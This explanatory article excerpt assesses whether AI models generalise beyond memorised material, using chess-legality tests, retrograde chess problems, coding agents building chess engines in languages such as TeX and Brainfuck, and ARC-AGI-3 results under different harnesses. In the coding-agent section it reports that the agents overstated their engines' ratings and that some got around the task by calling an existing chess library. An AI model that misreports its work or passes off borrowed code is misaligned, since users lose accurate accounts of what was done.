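| Model | Illegal, familiar | Illegal, near-familiar | Illegal, random | Average loss, familiar | Average loss, near-familiar | Average loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
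| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 82% | 96% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 28% | 68% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3% | 21% | 65% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12% | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8% | 52% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2% | 17% | 72% | 35 | 434 | 830 |

(The GPT rows use moves written as start and target squares, and the other two use standard chess notation. The GPT models showed the same pattern in both.)

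Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. In random positions, the GPT models without reasoning played no better than a program that picks legal moves at random, even when the researchers left out the illegal moves.

Human experts also rely on familiar patterns. They recognise common groups of pieces, and a random board contains few of them, so a person would probably choose weaker moves there too. Pleiss and colleagues accept this objection for the quality of moves. Random positions may also be harder, since even Leela Chess Zero, the self-play program, had an average loss ranging from 4 to 54 across the three sets.

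They reply by pointing to the illegal moves. The rules of movement are the same in every position, and checking a move against them takes a limited number of steps and no judgement, so a person who knows the rules should become slower on a strange board but not break them more often. In an earlier experiment they cite, experts and novices made errors less than 1% of the time when looking for checks, even when unfamiliar letters replaced the usual piece symbols. But nobody has tested people on these 1,500 positions, and a person would normally see a board rather than a line of text.

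Besides being less familiar, the random positions put the player to move in check far more often (54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions and 3.4% of the near-familiar ones). A player in check must deal with it immediately, which makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. Depending on the model, positions where the player is in check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal move in 22% of the random positions where it was in check and in only about 1% of the others, so its remaining errors were mostly failures to notice or answer a check. GPT-4o can't reason at length before answering, and even when it was not in check, its rate of illegal moves rose from 33% in near-familiar positions to 52% in random ones.

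The illegal-move figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is probably too high because the researchers limited its responses to 1,024 tokens, and 40% of its responses on random positions reached that limit. Excluding those responses, its rate of illegal moves is 54%.

Reasoning raised the ratio of GPT-5's loss in random positions to its loss in familiar ones from 16 to 25, and Pleiss and colleagues argue from this that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. The ratio is poor evidence for this, since it grew only because the loss in familiar positions fell almost to zero. Reasoning also removed most of the illegal moves in random positions, though it used about 17,000 tokens per position there, compared with 3,400 in familiar ones.

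Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained small chess models from scratch to control their training data. One model trained on 13.3 million positions from chess puzzles. On new puzzles that require a forced checkmate, it made a legal move 98.5% of the time and a correct move 82% of the time. Another model of the same design trained on 54,681 positions from complete games and made a legal move on the puzzles only 28% of the time. Tang attributes the difference mainly to the kind of positions in training, but the puzzle training set was also about 240 times larger.

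The puzzle model has 25 million parameters and can only play chess, but it beat ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on chess games, commentary and websites. ChessGPT found a correct move only 28% of the time. A high puzzle score is therefore weak evidence that a language model understands chess in general.

### Working out how a position arose

By late 2026, the models in these studies were well behind the best. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, on a rare kind of chess problem in which the solver has to work out the moves that led to a given position. In seven of the tasks, the solver has to produce a complete legal game of an exact length. In four others, it has to find the last moves, where only one ending is possible, and in one it has to find both possible last moves.

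Astra tried each task twice without tools and twice with the ability to run code. It failed to produce the required final answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and in 18 of 24 with code.

One task is to find a game of 45 single moves. Astra found a legal game of 47 and argued that 45 was impossible because a pawn on g6 would block a bishop. In the known solution, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn arrives. Astra had treated one order of events as the only one. In another task, it rejected a king's move because the king was in check before the move. The rules only require the king to be safe afterward.

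There are only 12 tasks and, more importantly, Pricope chose most of them partly because Astra had failed them. The results without tools include the attempts used for that selection. On the 58 tasks Pricope started from, Astra gave an acceptable answer in 39 of 116 attempts without tools (34%), which is a fairer estimate of its ability than 2 in 24.

Without human scores, we cannot tell how far a strong player would have outperformed Astra. Pricope suggests that Astra does badly because the web contains few worked explanations of such problems, but has not tested this hypothesis. The errors show that a model can know the rules of chess and still misapply them when a problem requires reasoning backwards.

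### Open problems in mathematics

Pricope contrasts these failures with AI's achievements in mathematics during the same months. In September 2026 OpenAI published an internal model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That model was more capable than Astra. In October OpenAI released hundreds of research manuscripts, also produced by an internal model. Astra had helped to solve long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

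Leaked test questions make scores on reworded school problems hard to interpret, but they can't explain these results because nobody had previously found the answers. The solutions are therefore strong evidence that models can do more than repeat what they have read.

They are weaker evidence against Sutskever's claim. Mathematics is among the subjects developers train models on most heavily, and a student who has practised a subject for 10,000 hours can also solve new problems in it.

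The published successes were also selected, but with the opposite bias from RetroChessBench. Neither these successes nor Astra's failures on 12 chosen chess tasks can show how often a model succeeds on problems that are new to it.

### Chess engines in TeX and Brainfuck

Coding provides a different kind of transfer, in which a model applies a well-known method in an unfamiliar programming language. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), Acher and Jézéquel describe 34 chess engines built by two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A coding agent is a language model that can write files, run programs and react to the results. The engines written from scratch cover 17 languages, from common ones such as Python and Rust to TeX, a typesetting language, and Brainfuck, which has only eight commands.

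The person in charge asked for an engine in a given language, installed missing tools and reported errors, but did not suggest any algorithms. The agents produced at least one working engine in every language. For several languages, including TeX, APL and Brainfuck, the researchers found no earlier open-source engine of comparable scope that an agent could have copied. The agents used much the same overall design in every language but adapted it to what each one could express.

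Claude Opus 4.6, which often gave illegal moves when it had to name a move at once, was also one of the models behind Claude Code in this study. A working engine has to find the legal moves in any position, so the model could evidently express the rules in a program more reliably than it could apply them in a single answer.

However, the agents had a lot of help from feedback. For standard positions, the exact number of legal move sequences to a given depth is known, so an agent can compare its engine's count with that number and look for a bug if they differ. Success after repeated testing is different from getting a new task right at the first attempt. In the less common languages, agents typically needed 25 to 50 prompts and cost an estimated $60 to $480 per engine, compared with a handful of prompts and $2 to $30 in the mainstream ones.

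Only the engines written in mainstream compiled languages reached ratings of about 1,900 to 2,100. The others were hundreds or thousands of points weaker, perhaps partly because some languages run too slowly for a deep search.

The agents also overestimated their engines' ratings by 200 to 1,100 points, mainly because they tested the engines in too few games, and the games were too short. A few engines got around the task by calling an existing chess library. Acher and Jézéquel found one such engine that was supposed to be written in CSS, a language for styling web pages.

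### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 also gives the player no known method to rely on. Its small puzzle games are played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately different in kind, so that practice on the public games should be of limited use.

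Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. The often-quoted human score of 100% therefore means that each game can be solved by some people, not necessarily by everyone.

The score depends on how efficiently a player solves each level. If the AI needs a actions and a fairly efficient human tester needed h, its score for the level is

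S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels have more weight, so in a five-level game, an AI that matched the person on the first level and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, the highest of four leading models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next versions did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 then reached 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November. Models from Google and Anthropic scored 99% and 98% the same month.

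That 100% comes from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The choice of set-up can greatly affect the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapted set-up and 62.7% with the standard one.

### Why the set-up changes the score

Such a set-up is called a harness. It is the software that surrounds a model and determines which tools the model can use and what information it keeps between requests, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface. Only the notes a model writes carry over from turn to turn, so it has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they fit.

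The table gives the results that ARC Prize published for GPT-6 Astra under both.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's weights are the same in both columns, so the difference can't come from what it learned in training. The adapter also contains no hints about the games. Most likely, Astra could work out the rules under either harness but lost much of its progress when it had to rely on its own notes. People playing the games remember their earlier thoughts, so the adapter is closer to the human test in that respect. ARC Prize takes a stricter view of what general intelligence requires, and thinks a future system should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

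The choice of harness affects comparisons over time. TNW points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

A harness can also contain a solution that people have worked out. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. Early tests support his distinction. Researchers designed harnesses around three public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the whole public set. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game and stayed at 0% in another. Its designers had in effect overfitted the harness to certain games without changing the model.

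With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more attempts than people, even on games it solved. For games of this kind, Astra's result contradicts the view that models learn new tasks less efficiently than people.

Developers may also train for the tests, as Sutskever suspected. The two earlier ARC tests used static puzzles, and developers could generate millions of similar ones and train on the solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a sign that something like this happened. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code in its reasoning, treating 3 as green, although the prompt contained neither the code nor the name of the test. The foundation believes that developers trained leading models on such data, by accident or on purpose.

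Developers could also have generated lookalikes of the new games once the 25 public ones were available. ARC Prize reports no sign that OpenAI did this with Astra, but outsiders can't inspect the training data. If OpenAI did, Astra would still have had to work out the private games, which were deliberately made different from the public ones. But the distribution shift would be smaller than the one models faced in March, and the score would be weaker evidence of how Astra handles a kind of task nobody has prepared it for.

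High scores on the earlier ARC tests did not guarantee a high score on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first test and 81.7% on the second in November, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.
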